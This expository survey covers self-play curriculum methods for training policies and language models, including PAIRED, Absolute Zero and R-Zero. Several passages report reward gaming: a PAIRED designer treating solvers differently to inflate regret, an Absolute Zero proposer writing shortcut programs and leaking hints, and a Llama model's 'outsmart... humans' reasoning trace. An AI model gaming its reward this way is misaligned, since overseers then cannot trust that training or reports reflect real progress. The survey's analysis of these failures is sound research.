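For the larger experiment, the team trained the policies on scenes of up to ten objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and gave them camera images as well as the objects' positions. Each policy used 256 GPUs, compared with one in the block experiments. None of the test objects had appeared in training. The table gives success rates over 100 trials per task. YCB is a set of objects that roboticists use as a benchmark.

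| Task | Number of objects | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push blocks | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 100, 99, 97, 96 |
| Lift a block | 1, 3 | 100, 99 |
| Stack blocks | 2, 3, 4 | 100, 66, 0 |
| Push YCB objects | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 98, 93, 84, 47 |
| Lift a YCB object | 1, 3 | 82, 64 |
| Set a table | 5 | 100 |
| Tangram puzzle | 7 | 99 |
| Stand up dominoes | 5 | 96 |
| Place chess pieces | 4 | 94 |
| Trap two balls with cylinders | 6 | 28 |
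| Build a rainbow from arches | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 76, 52, 23, 19, 9 |

For a policy that had never practised these tasks, this was a strong result in 2021. Bob did badly where the order of placement mattered, as in a tower of four blocks, or where the shapes were awkward to handle, such as rolling balls and curved arches. The number of objects was not the main difficulty, as the tangram puzzle shows. Bob's success rate fell from 100 per cent with two blocks to 0 per cent with four, which also shows a limit of Alice's curriculum, since building towers is the kind of skill that a sequence of goals should encourage.

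All of this took place in simulation. The method requires an environment that a program can reset, because Bob has to start from the same state as Alice.

### Later robotics work

Jansonnie and colleagues later kept the demonstrated tasks, the 1 and 5 points for Alice and the cloning, but built Bob out of four reusable skills and trained a new controller to combine them for each new task. Without further training, Bob's self-play policy moved a cube to its target 94 per cent of the time in a larger workspace, but only 2 per cent of the time with the gripper locked shut and never with a wall in the way. The controllers, which had the advantage of training on each task, succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the wall and 52 per cent with the locked gripper. On a real arm, without further training, they succeeded 83 per cent of the time in the larger workspace and 59 per cent with the wall.

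In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), a teacher learns to produce traffic scenarios in which the student's vehicles crash. Some scenarios might be impossible to survive, so the teacher also takes control of every vehicle and tries to get through without a collision. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a language model as the proposer. Its prompt lists the robot's skills and its past successes and failures, with instructions to consider a simpler task after failures and to build on the robot's skills after successes.

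## PAIRED: paying the proposer for the gap between two solvers

OpenAI's Alice earned points when Bob failed, but her tasks stayed possible because she had to demonstrate them first. A proposer that builds the environment has no such check. If it places the walls of a maze, it never has to walk through the maze itself, so it can wall off the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) replaces the demonstration with a second solver that attempts the same maze. The proposer, here called the designer, is rewarded with the gap between the two solvers' scores.

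PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls, and the designer learns to choose them. The aim is to train one solver, the protagonist, to handle layouts not seen in training. The other solver, the antagonist, provides an estimate of what was achievable in each layout.

### Three players, one number

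Let U_P be the protagonist's total reward on a maze, and U_A the antagonist's. The regret is U_A − U_P, and all three rewards come from it:

- The designer earns U_A − U_P.
- The antagonist also earns U_A − U_P.
- The protagonist earns U_P − U_A.

To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues had each solver attempt the maze several times, then subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. In their best-performing settings, they also replaced negative regret with zero.

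Within a single maze, neither solver can affect the other's score, so each can raise its own reward only by navigating better. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried giving the solvers the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, while the designer still earned regret. With the ordinary reward, the solvers learned to complete longer routes. Dennis and colleagues suspected that regret was a noisy signal for a solver because it varies with the other solver's luck. However, the settings that did best on unfamiliar mazes trained both solvers on regret. *JaxUED* (2024), a software library for this kind of training, uses the ordinary reward.

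### Why the designer leaves a way through

In the maze experiments, a solver that reaches the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T, earns 1 − 0.9M/T, and one that never reaches it earns 0. The table uses T = 250 and invented step counts, and ignores the discount on later rewards. It compares PAIRED with a purely adversarial ("minimax") designer, which earns the negative of the protagonist's score.

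| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Adversarial designer | PAIRED designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room: both arrive in 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Detour of 25 steps: the protagonist succeeds one time in ten | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.82 |
| Detour of 25 steps: the protagonist never succeeds | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Maze of 100 steps: only the antagonist succeeds | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
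| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial designer can earn at most 0, which it can guarantee by walling off the goal. In any solvable maze, the protagonist might reach the goal and push the designer's reward below 0. PAIRED rewards the designer for the gap between the two solvers' scores, so a walled-off goal earns it 0 because both solvers score 0.

PAIRED also gives the designer more reward for the 25-step detour than for the 100-step maze, because the antagonist loses reward for every extra step. The designer therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the regret disappears and the designer has to look for a harder one. Alice's time penalty in the 2017 mazes similarly pushed her towards short tasks.

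### The alliance and the theorem

The designer and the antagonist receive the same reward, so if the antagonist handles corners well and the protagonist doesn't, a maze full of corners benefits both. The three players' rewards add up to the regret rather than zero, so the game is general-sum. Dennis and colleagues treat the designer and the antagonist as a single player, which turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game where one side maximizes regret and the other minimizes it.

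PAIRED's main theorem assumes that the three policies form an equilibrium and that the designer's and antagonist's policies are jointly a best response to the protagonist, so that no change to both at once would increase the regret. Under these assumptions, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, so no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret across all the environments the designer could build. The proof merges the designer and antagonist into one player and applies the minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

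The joint condition asks for more than an ordinary equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing alone. Suppose the protagonist can cross only open rooms. Each cell shows the regret that both allies earn:

| | Antagonist can cross only open rooms | Antagonist can also solve long mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Designer builds open rooms | 0 | 0 |
| Designer builds long mazes | 0 | 0.64 |

In the top-left cell, the designer gains nothing by building mazes that the antagonist can't solve, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes it never sees. All three players are at an equilibrium, and the protagonist never learns to solve a maze. The designer and antagonist would have to change together to reach 0.64. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which guarantees little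 if the antagonist performs poorly.

A minimax-regret policy is attractive because it avoids failing where success was possible. In one example from the PAIRED paper, there are six policies and five environments. One policy scores 75 everywhere, and each of the others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. These specialists average 80, so training on random environments would favour them. Each specialist has a regret of 100 in some environment, while the first policy's regret is never more than 25, so minimax regret selects the first policy, which always succeeds.

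Dennis and colleagues prove that this holds generally if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. Their own maze reward doesn't meet the second condition, because successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9, while the worst success is only 0.1 above failure. The theorem about equilibria still applies, but it doesn't guarantee success wherever success is possible.

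### Raising regret without teaching the protagonist

The allies earn regret whether or not the protagonist can learn from the mazes that produce it. The designer can increase regret by treating the two solvers differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, report that this seems to have happened when Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a robot-control problem in which the designer could change a joint's resistance during an episode. The designer applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed.

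The researchers never established how the designer told the two solvers apart. The solvers may have drifted into different states, so that the robot's position revealed which policy was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states the designer could recognise, but this is conjecture.

The designer has no such opportunity in a maze, because the layout is complete before either solver starts. Dennis and colleagues' published robot experiment also removed it by showing the designer only the current time step and applying the same forces to both solvers. For games in which the adversary is another player, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead restricts the adversary to strategies that would be a best response to some partner.

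Even when both solvers face the same environments, the designer and antagonist can settle on an arbitrary convention. For example, a corridor might split left and right, with a hidden goal worth 1 at one end and a penalty of 1 at the other. If the designer always puts the goal on the left and the antagonist has learned to go left, the antagonist scores 1 while a protagonist that guesses averages 0. The protagonist sees the same corridors and can learn to go left too, but the designer and antagonist could then switch to the right. If the antagonist adapted faster each time, regret would keep reappearing and the protagonist would learn nothing lasting.

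The regret estimate can be positive even when the two solvers are identical, because it compares the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. If both guess in the corridor and each has four attempts, the antagonist's best score averages 0.875 and the protagonist's average score is 0, so the designer receives an expected reward of 0.875. For a task worth 1 or 0, with both solvers succeeding at rate p and n attempts each, the expected estimate is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals the expected reward under the rule that gives the proposer 1 minus the share of successful attempts, or 0 if all or none succeed. So when the antagonist has no real advantage, PAIRED behaves like a learnability reward, and it also rewards tasks that depend only on luck.

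### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

The designer built each maze on a grid with 169 free squares. It placed the solver, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, and received its reward only when the maze was complete. The solvers had a memory but could see only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with the adversarial designer, a version of that designer using populations of designers and solvers, and random placement (domain randomization).

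The PAIRED designer began with short routes and few walls and gradually built longer routes. Neither the adversarial designers nor random placement steadily increased route length. The protagonist trained with PAIRED learned to complete longer routes than solvers trained with any other method.

They then tested the protagonists on hand-designed mazes that had not appeared in training, with ten attempts by each of five training runs. In easy layouts, such as four connected rooms, most methods did well. The hardest two separated them:

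| Test maze | PAIRED (%) | Adversarial designer (%) | Random placement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Maze | 18 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED transferred better to these unfamiliar mazes but still failed most of the time on both. The method also depended on how the designer placed its walls. When the designer instead filled in the grid square by square, the longest routes that the solvers learned to complete averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the original scheme. Dennis and colleagues suggested that an untrained designer filling in the grid this way mostly builds impossible mazes. Both solvers score 0 on these, so regret doesn't reward the designer for building them, but it also gives no signal about how to build possible ones.

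The second test used a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop while the designer pushed on its joints. Over the first 300 rounds of training, Dennis and colleagues raised the designer's maximum force from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength. After that, the adversarial designer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED designer kept the task feasible, and its protagonist coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

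### Weak antagonists and runaway ones

True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, whose score we call U*. The measured regret is (U* − U_P) − (U* − U_A), the protagonist's shortfall minus the antagonist's. If the best possible score on a maze is 0.9 and both solvers score 0.5, the designer gets no reward, even though the protagonist still has plenty to learn there. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) likewise notes that if the antagonist stops improving during training, the designer can't help the protagonist improve further.

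Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist in two ways. One variant trained a population of solvers and measured regret as the best member's score minus the average. Another trained two solvers and treated whichever scored higher as the antagonist. Both variants solved some of the hard test mazes but did worse than the original. Dennis and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed alliance between designer and antagonist matters, since the designer can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing. The population variant also changed the number of solvers and the number of attempts per solver, so its comparison with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the alliance.

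PAIRED can also fail when the antagonist gets too far ahead of the protagonist. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the designer sets 12 points that define the track. Early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses, and it never recovered. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, but the protagonist kept failing on them while the antagonist kept doing well. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to do so from the same data with the same algorithm.

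The reward formula worked as written here. The designer had found easy tasks that only the antagonist could do, and these earned high rewards for as long as the protagonist failed to learn from them. Neither the designer nor the antagonist had an incentive to change, since progress by the protagonist would have lowered both their rewards.

In mazes, Mediratta and colleagues found a different fault. The designer's choices lost their randomness early, and it settled on a narrow range of layouts. They tried three changes to PAIRED:

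- **An entropy bonus**, which pays a policy for keeping its choices varied, for the designer and both solvers.
- **Behavioural cloning**, borrowed from OpenAI's Alice and Bob, with the protagonist copying the antagonist. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.
- **A search-based designer** in place of the trained one. It edits levels at random and uses the gap between the two solvers' scores to choose which levels to replay or edit next.

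They tested the bonus and the cloning separately and together, with a budget of 25 walls, and averaged the results over 12 test mazes and five runs. Their table also includes Robust PLR, which has no learned designer. It generates random mazes, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them.

| Method | Mean solve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24 |
| With entropy bonus | 45 |
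| With one-way cloning | 18 |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 59 |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 39 |
| Robust PLR | 64 |

Cloning without the bonus did no better than plain PAIRED, perhaps because a solver gains little from copying an antagonist that sees only a narrow set of mazes. The best combination also varied with the environment. In car racing, the bonus with two-way cloning beat Robust PLR on tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the bonus alone did best, ahead of the search-based designer. On a simulated two-legged walker, the search-based designer beat plain PAIRED but not ACCEL, an earlier search method that estimates regret from a single solver. So PAIRED can match the methods that search through random levels, but only with tuning that the theory does not specify.

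### When the remaining regret teaches nothing

The regret objective has a problem that even perfect training would not fix. Beukman, Coward and colleagues studied environments in which some regret is irreducible because the solver lacks the information it would need to do better (*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2024). Their designer could choose between ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9 and the forked corridor described earlier, where a wrong guess is penalised by 1. Regret on the corridor stays at 1 however long the solver trains, because guessing is the best it can do. Regret on ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the designer keeps choosing corridors and the solver hardly practises on mazes.

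Their lever game shows the loss clearly. One of 64 levers is correct and earns 1, and pulling any other loses 1. The designer decides whether the solver can see which lever is correct. If it can't, the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Random guessing then scores about −9.7 on average, while the best possible score is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret can't exceed 2. A solver trained on high-regret levels almost never saw the answer during training, and in tests it failed even when the answer was visible.

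That solver still had a minimax-regret policy, meaning its worst-case regret was as low as any policy could achieve. The theorem gives no further guarantee for levels where regret is smaller.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. After the first stage, it excludes levels that the solver can't tell apart from those it has already faced, then selects from the rest. The solver's behaviour in the earlier situations stays fixed. They prove that, if each stage reaches its equilibrium, worst-case regret on the remaining levels never rises and the original guarantee still holds. ReMiDi solved the visible levers perfectly and did as well as the baseline on the hidden ones. In a test that mixed walking with an unguessable action, a simulated four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi scored 257 on walking, compared with −50 for the baseline.

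They designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, which they note has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. Their baseline was Robust PLR with an exact measure of regret, which PAIRED does not have. They think rough estimates of regret may partly hide the problem, and they expect it to matter more as the estimates improve.

### After the antagonist

Later methods often drop the second solver, which takes a lot of compute. *JaxUED* compares methods on a fixed budget of steps and counts both solvers' steps, so PAIRED's protagonist gets only half of them. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common substitute, which replaces the antagonist's score with the solver's own highest past score on the same level.

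These substitutes can also go wrong. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual regret estimates tracked the solver's success rate instead of its regret, so solvers spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. They proposed training on levels that the solver completes only some of the time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) likewise favours scoring levels by p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, rather than by regret, partly because regret needs an optimal policy that is rarely available. But p(1 − p) is highest at a solve rate of one half, which is the rate for guessing in the forked corridor, so it would pick the same useless task.

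Work on language models has kept PAIRED's idea of regret more often than its three players. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), a creator selects the prompts on which a solver has high regret and writes variations of them, to find prompts that are hard but still solvable. *COvolve* (2026) has language models write both the environments and the policies as computer programs, in a two-player zero-sum game. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), restates PAIRED's formula for generated questions and treats regret as having the same purpose as a learnability reward. When a language model can attempt the same question many times, one solver's attempts can replace the antagonist using little compute, provided that something else can confirm the right answer.

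## Absolute Zero: one language model in both roles

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model to write small programs, turn them into puzzles and solve them, with reinforcement learning updating the same weights for both roles. A Python interpreter checks the model's answers, and there is no second solver like PAIRED's antagonist.

The "zero" refers to the data for this stage of training. Zhao and colleagues gave the model no human-written questions or answers, only one program that returns its input. But they started from existing models, mostly Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

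### Three puzzles from one program

Each task starts as a triplet: a program, an input and the output that the program returns. One program among the paper's examples sorts a list, multiplies each number by a weight that falls along the list, and adds up the results. In condensed form:

```python
def f(elements):
    n = len(elements)
    ordered = sorted(elements)
    return sum(ordered[i] * (n - i) for i in range(n))
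```

For the list [1, 2, 2, 3], the output is 1×4 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 17. Hiding a different part of the triplet gives a different puzzle:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must produce | How the interpreter checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 2, 3] | The output, 17 | Compares the two values |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | Any input that gives 20 | Runs the program on the solver's input |
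| Induction | Five input–output pairs and a short description | A program that fits them | Runs the solver's program, including on hidden pairs |

Abduction needs its own check because several inputs can give the same output. Here [1, 2, 3, 4], [4, 3, 2, 1] and [20] are all correct answers.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a new program and one input, and the interpreter computes the output. The proposer can therefore set a deduction puzzle without knowing its answer. For induction, the system picks an earlier program, and the proposer writes a set of inputs (ten in the paper's example) and a message to help the solver. Running the program proves that a solution exists, as Alice's demonstrations did for Bob, but not that the solver has any chance of finding it.

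### Past tasks, validity checks and penalties

The system keeps valid triplets in three buffers, one for each task type. The base model fills them with its own tasks before training starts. Later, when the proposer writes a deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains six triplets drawn at random from the buffer and an instruction to write something different. If a batch contains too few valid new tasks, the system fills the rest of the batch with old ones.

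As in Pu and colleagues' loop, a new program must run without error and return the same output twice. It must also avoid banned modules, including those for random numbers, dates and hashing. These checks test only validity, and Pu and colleagues later studied what happens without them. Every valid triplet enters a buffer, whatever reward it earned. The solver trains on all the valid tasks in the current batch, including those it always or never solves. Difficulty affects only the proposer's reward, and through it the tasks the proposer writes later.

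The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. In the paper's basic formula a wrong answer earns 0, but the full reward is −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a badly formatted one. Over well-formatted attempts, the solver's average reward is therefore 1.5p − 0.5, which still rises linearly with the solve rate p. The proposer also gets −1 if its task fails the checks and at least 0 if the task is valid, so even a trivial or impossible task earns a higher reward than an invalid one.

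### Which tasks earn the proposer most

Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the solver's eight attempts that succeed, or zero when all eight fail or all succeed. The highest possible reward is therefore 0.875, for a task solved exactly once. But the proposer controls only the task's underlying solve rate, p, and s also depends partly on luck. A task with a solve rate of 0.05 gets 0.875 only about 28 per cent of the time, and usually gets zero.

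Averaged over that luck, the reward for n attempts is the now familiar (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest when 1 − p = n^(−1/(n−1)). For eight attempts, the peak is an expected reward of about 0.65 at a solve rate of about 0.26. The table shows how the curve changes with the number of attempts. Its values come from the formula and are not measurements from training:

| Solve rate p | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
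|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Best solve rate** | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The calculation follows an argument in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the Absolute Zero reward for a proposer that writes software bugs. The paper gives the best solve rate as "around 0.2" for eight attempts. The adapted reward is the original multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it peaks at the same solve rate, 0.26.

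With eight attempts per task, a task that the solver gets right one time in five and a task that it gets right one time in three both have an expected reward of 0.63. So the formula strongly discourages the proposer from setting trivial or hopeless tasks but hardly distinguishes between those in the middle.

The small number of attempts keeps the proposer away from nearly impossible tasks. If the system measured the solver's success rate p exactly, the reward would be highest for a task that the solver almost never solved. More accurate measurement would therefore push the proposer towards harder tasks.

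Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards in training as "mildly adversarial", because when one role's reward rose, the other's often fell. The formula predicts this for tasks that the solver gets right more than about a quarter of the time. Their stated objective adds the two rewards, but in training they compare each output's reward with the average for its role and task type.

### Rare success is not the same as learning

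The proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* depends only on how often the solver failed before training on the task. Zhao and colleagues call it a learnability reward, meant to capture how much the model would improve by training on the task, and their abstract describes a model that proposes tasks to "maximize its own learning progress". But the formula doesn't measure improvement. *CompassPlay* more accurately calls it a difficulty reward.

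The distinction matters because a solver's success rate can be low for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose a program does a calculation far too long for the solver to follow, then returns the remainder after dividing the result by four. A solver that guesses will be right about one time in four. The proposer's expected reward is then 0.65, almost the highest possible, even though the solver may learn nothing.

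Wei and colleagues describe a different route, which they think is open to Absolute Zero. A proposer could keep setting long multiplications and lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improved. Solve rates would stay near the value that earns the proposer the most reward, while the solver practised only one narrow skill.

Zhao and colleagues' records give some evidence against the crudest versions of this. As the general-purpose 7B model (7 billion weights) trained, its programs became more complex on two standard measures, and both the programs and their answers became more varied. A proposer that relied on puzzles with four possible answers would probably have produced less variety. These measures don't show whether the tasks taught the solver anything.

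Theoretical results suggest that the best tasks for learning are somewhat easier than those that give the proposer the highest reward. Foster and colleagues' upper bound on improvement was proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at one half. *J-Zero* (2026) cites a proof that the variance of a task's rewards also sets a lower bound on the expected improvement, and for right-or-wrong rewards this variance is again p(1 − p). At a solve rate of 0.26, p(1 − p) is about three-quarters of its maximum. At 0.06, the rate that maximises the proposer's reward with 64 attempts, it is about a quarter.

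Results are mixed on whether moving the target solve rate to one half helps. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave the Absolute Zero proposer a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent. *SPICE* (2025), a self-play system that draws on a collection of documents, compared four proposer rewards, including the Absolute Zero formula, and a reward that peaks at one half gave the best results on every benchmark. The two systems differ in many ways besides the reward, so the results may not conflict, but they give no reason to think one target is best everywhere.

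In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), one model both proposes and solves optimisation problems, such as planning under limited resources. The proposer must supply a valid problem and code that solves it, and earns more for problems with many variables and constraints that depend on each other. The system updates its target structure to match problems that the current solver finds moderately difficult, but it doesn't reward the proposer directly for the solver's failures. Jiang and colleagues report that this reward beat a baseline that used solve rates.

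### Gains by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested each model on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which used the training puzzles. Each score in the table is an average of percentages, and the overall gain weights coding and mathematics equally.

| Model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
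| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

Absolute Zero concludes that larger models gain more. This pattern is clear for the three coding models but much weaker for the two general-purpose Qwen models, which gained 7.0 and 8.0 points. The 14B coding model began about 8 points behind the general-purpose 14B model on mathematics and finished 1 point ahead, so much of its larger gain made up for a low start. Some of the tests are also short. The 14B coding model went from no correct answers to seven on the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where each question is worth 3.3 points.

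The 7B coding model scored 50.4 overall. The best earlier model of the same size in the comparison, trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6. Models trained on human mathematics questions were still better at mathematics, where the strongest scored 45.8 and the 7B coding model scored 39.1.

The most surprising result is that coding puzzles improved mathematics so much. Zhao and colleagues note that models trained on human-curated coding data gained an average of only 0.65 points on mathematics, compared with 10.9 and 15.2 for their two 7B models. This comparison somewhat overstates self-play's advantage, because four of the six curated-data models began from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0, close to the self-play models' final scores. The other two began from the same coding model as the self-play run and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play still has a large advantage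 over those two.

To see what kind of improvement this was, Chae and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k answers to a question was right, using 3B and 7B coding models. Self-play raised this chance when k was small. At large k the original model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. So self-play seems mostly to have made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already find. This matches what Yang found when comparing released models.

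### What training the proposer added

For the question of incentives, the most informative experiment is the one in which Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer. The model still wrote tasks, but only its solving answers affected its weights. They ran this and three other variants on the general-purpose 7B model:

| Variant | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
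| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

When the proposer was not trained, the model kept 5.6 of its 7.0 points of improvement. Showing the proposer past tasks mattered about twice as much as rewarding it. Zhao and colleagues concluded that training the proposer is helpful but may not be the most critical part of the system for now. They suspect that learning both roles at once may cause interference. They report one score per variant, with no range across repeated runs, so the 1.4-point difference could be partly noise.

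An untrained proposer still changes, because both roles share weights and training the solver changes how the model writes tasks. The proposer's prompts also cover much of what the reward is for. They call for programs that require "deep algorithmic reasoning", list difficulty and creativity among the criteria, and in the induction version call for puzzles that are challenging but not impossible. The experiment therefore compares the reward plus these instructions with the instructions alone.

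The same problem affects the evidence that tasks grew harder. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and had the original and trained 7B models answer each one eight times. Questions from later stages had lower solve rates. The reward could explain this, but so could prompts that ask for difficult tasks and show the model its own past work. They also ran a version in which the proposer received no updates of its own, but they reported only that the model's outputs stayed more random, not how hard its questions became.

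If the reward had little influence on what the proposer wrote, the lack of obvious degenerate tasks in these runs is weak evidence about what stronger or longer training would produce.

### Hints, shortcuts and other attempts that failed

Zhao and colleagues list several changes that didn't help. Two concern information passing from the proposer to the solver.

The proposer sometimes left comments in its programs explaining what they did. The researchers deleted these comments to make the puzzles harder, but performance dropped significantly. Absolute Zero suggests that comments were the proposer's only way of giving the solver hints, and that hints made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. The reward would favor such hints, because raising a solve rate from near zero to a quarter raises both roles' rewards. A comment that gave away the answer would give the proposer no reward, since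 the solver would always succeed.

Some programs also contained global variables that revealed the answer, and removing them hurt performance too. Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation here, which could also apply to comments. Because the system altered the program after the proposer wrote it, the reward no longer matched what the proposer had produced. They didn't test either explanation, and in the final system they left comments and variables in place.

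In another experiment, the researchers had the proposer build new programs out of old ones, hoping the puzzles would get harder over time. The model often wrote a new program that just returned the old program's result, which met the requirement without making the puzzle harder. The researchers suggested penalizing this shortcut but left that for later work.

The remaining attempts mostly made no noticeable difference:

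- A fourth task type asked the solver to predict which error a program would raise.
- Extra rewards encouraged the proposer to write more complex or more varied programs.
- Starting the buffers with problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, raised early coding scores. They then levelled off at about the same point as before, and mathematics scores were lower.

Drawing the example tasks from the most recent ones, instead of at random from the whole buffer, led to what Zhao and colleagues call "potential collapse".

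### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also report some worrying reasoning from the Llama model. At step 132 of training, while planning a puzzle, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this the "uh-oh moment", say they saw several such cases, and conclude that such self-improving systems still need oversight.

The passage comes from a model in the proposer role, which was instructed to write a hard puzzle, described as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". In the same passage, the model plans to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose output would be difficult to predict. Its talk of outsmarting machines and people restates that assignment in lurid terms. The example shows the model pursuing this aim only by writing a puzzle, and one published passage can't show that self-play caused the wording.

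Apart from the format penalties, both rewards depend only on whether programs run and whether answers are correct, so training would not discourage such reasoning if it led to a puzzle of suitable difficulty.

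## R-Zero and the collapse experiments: when agreement stands in for a correct answer

Absolute Zero relied on a Python interpreter to check answers. For most questions a model makes up, including ordinary math word problems, no program can supply the right answer. Several systems use agreement instead. The solver answers the same question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct.

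With a reliable verifier, a solver can increase its reward only by being right more often, but when the reward comes from a vote among its own answers, it can also do so by giving the same wrong answer more consistently.

### How R-Zero labels its own questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one language model: a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The copies have separate weights and take turns to train. One round goes as follows:

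1. The challenger trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the split among those answers sets the challenger's reward.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The program keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one, which becomes the question's label.
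3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The challenger's prompt also asks for a final answer, but neither reward uses it. Chen and colleagues argue that because both roles come from the same model, there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's.

If a is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns 1 − 2|a − ½|:

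| Answers that match the most common one | Challenger's reward | Does the solver train on the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | No |
| 8 of 10 | 0.4 | No |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1 of 10 (all different) | 0.2 | No |

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The label is 12, and the challenger earns the full reward of 1. The solver then trains on the question, earning 1 each time it answers 12 and nothing when it answers 15.

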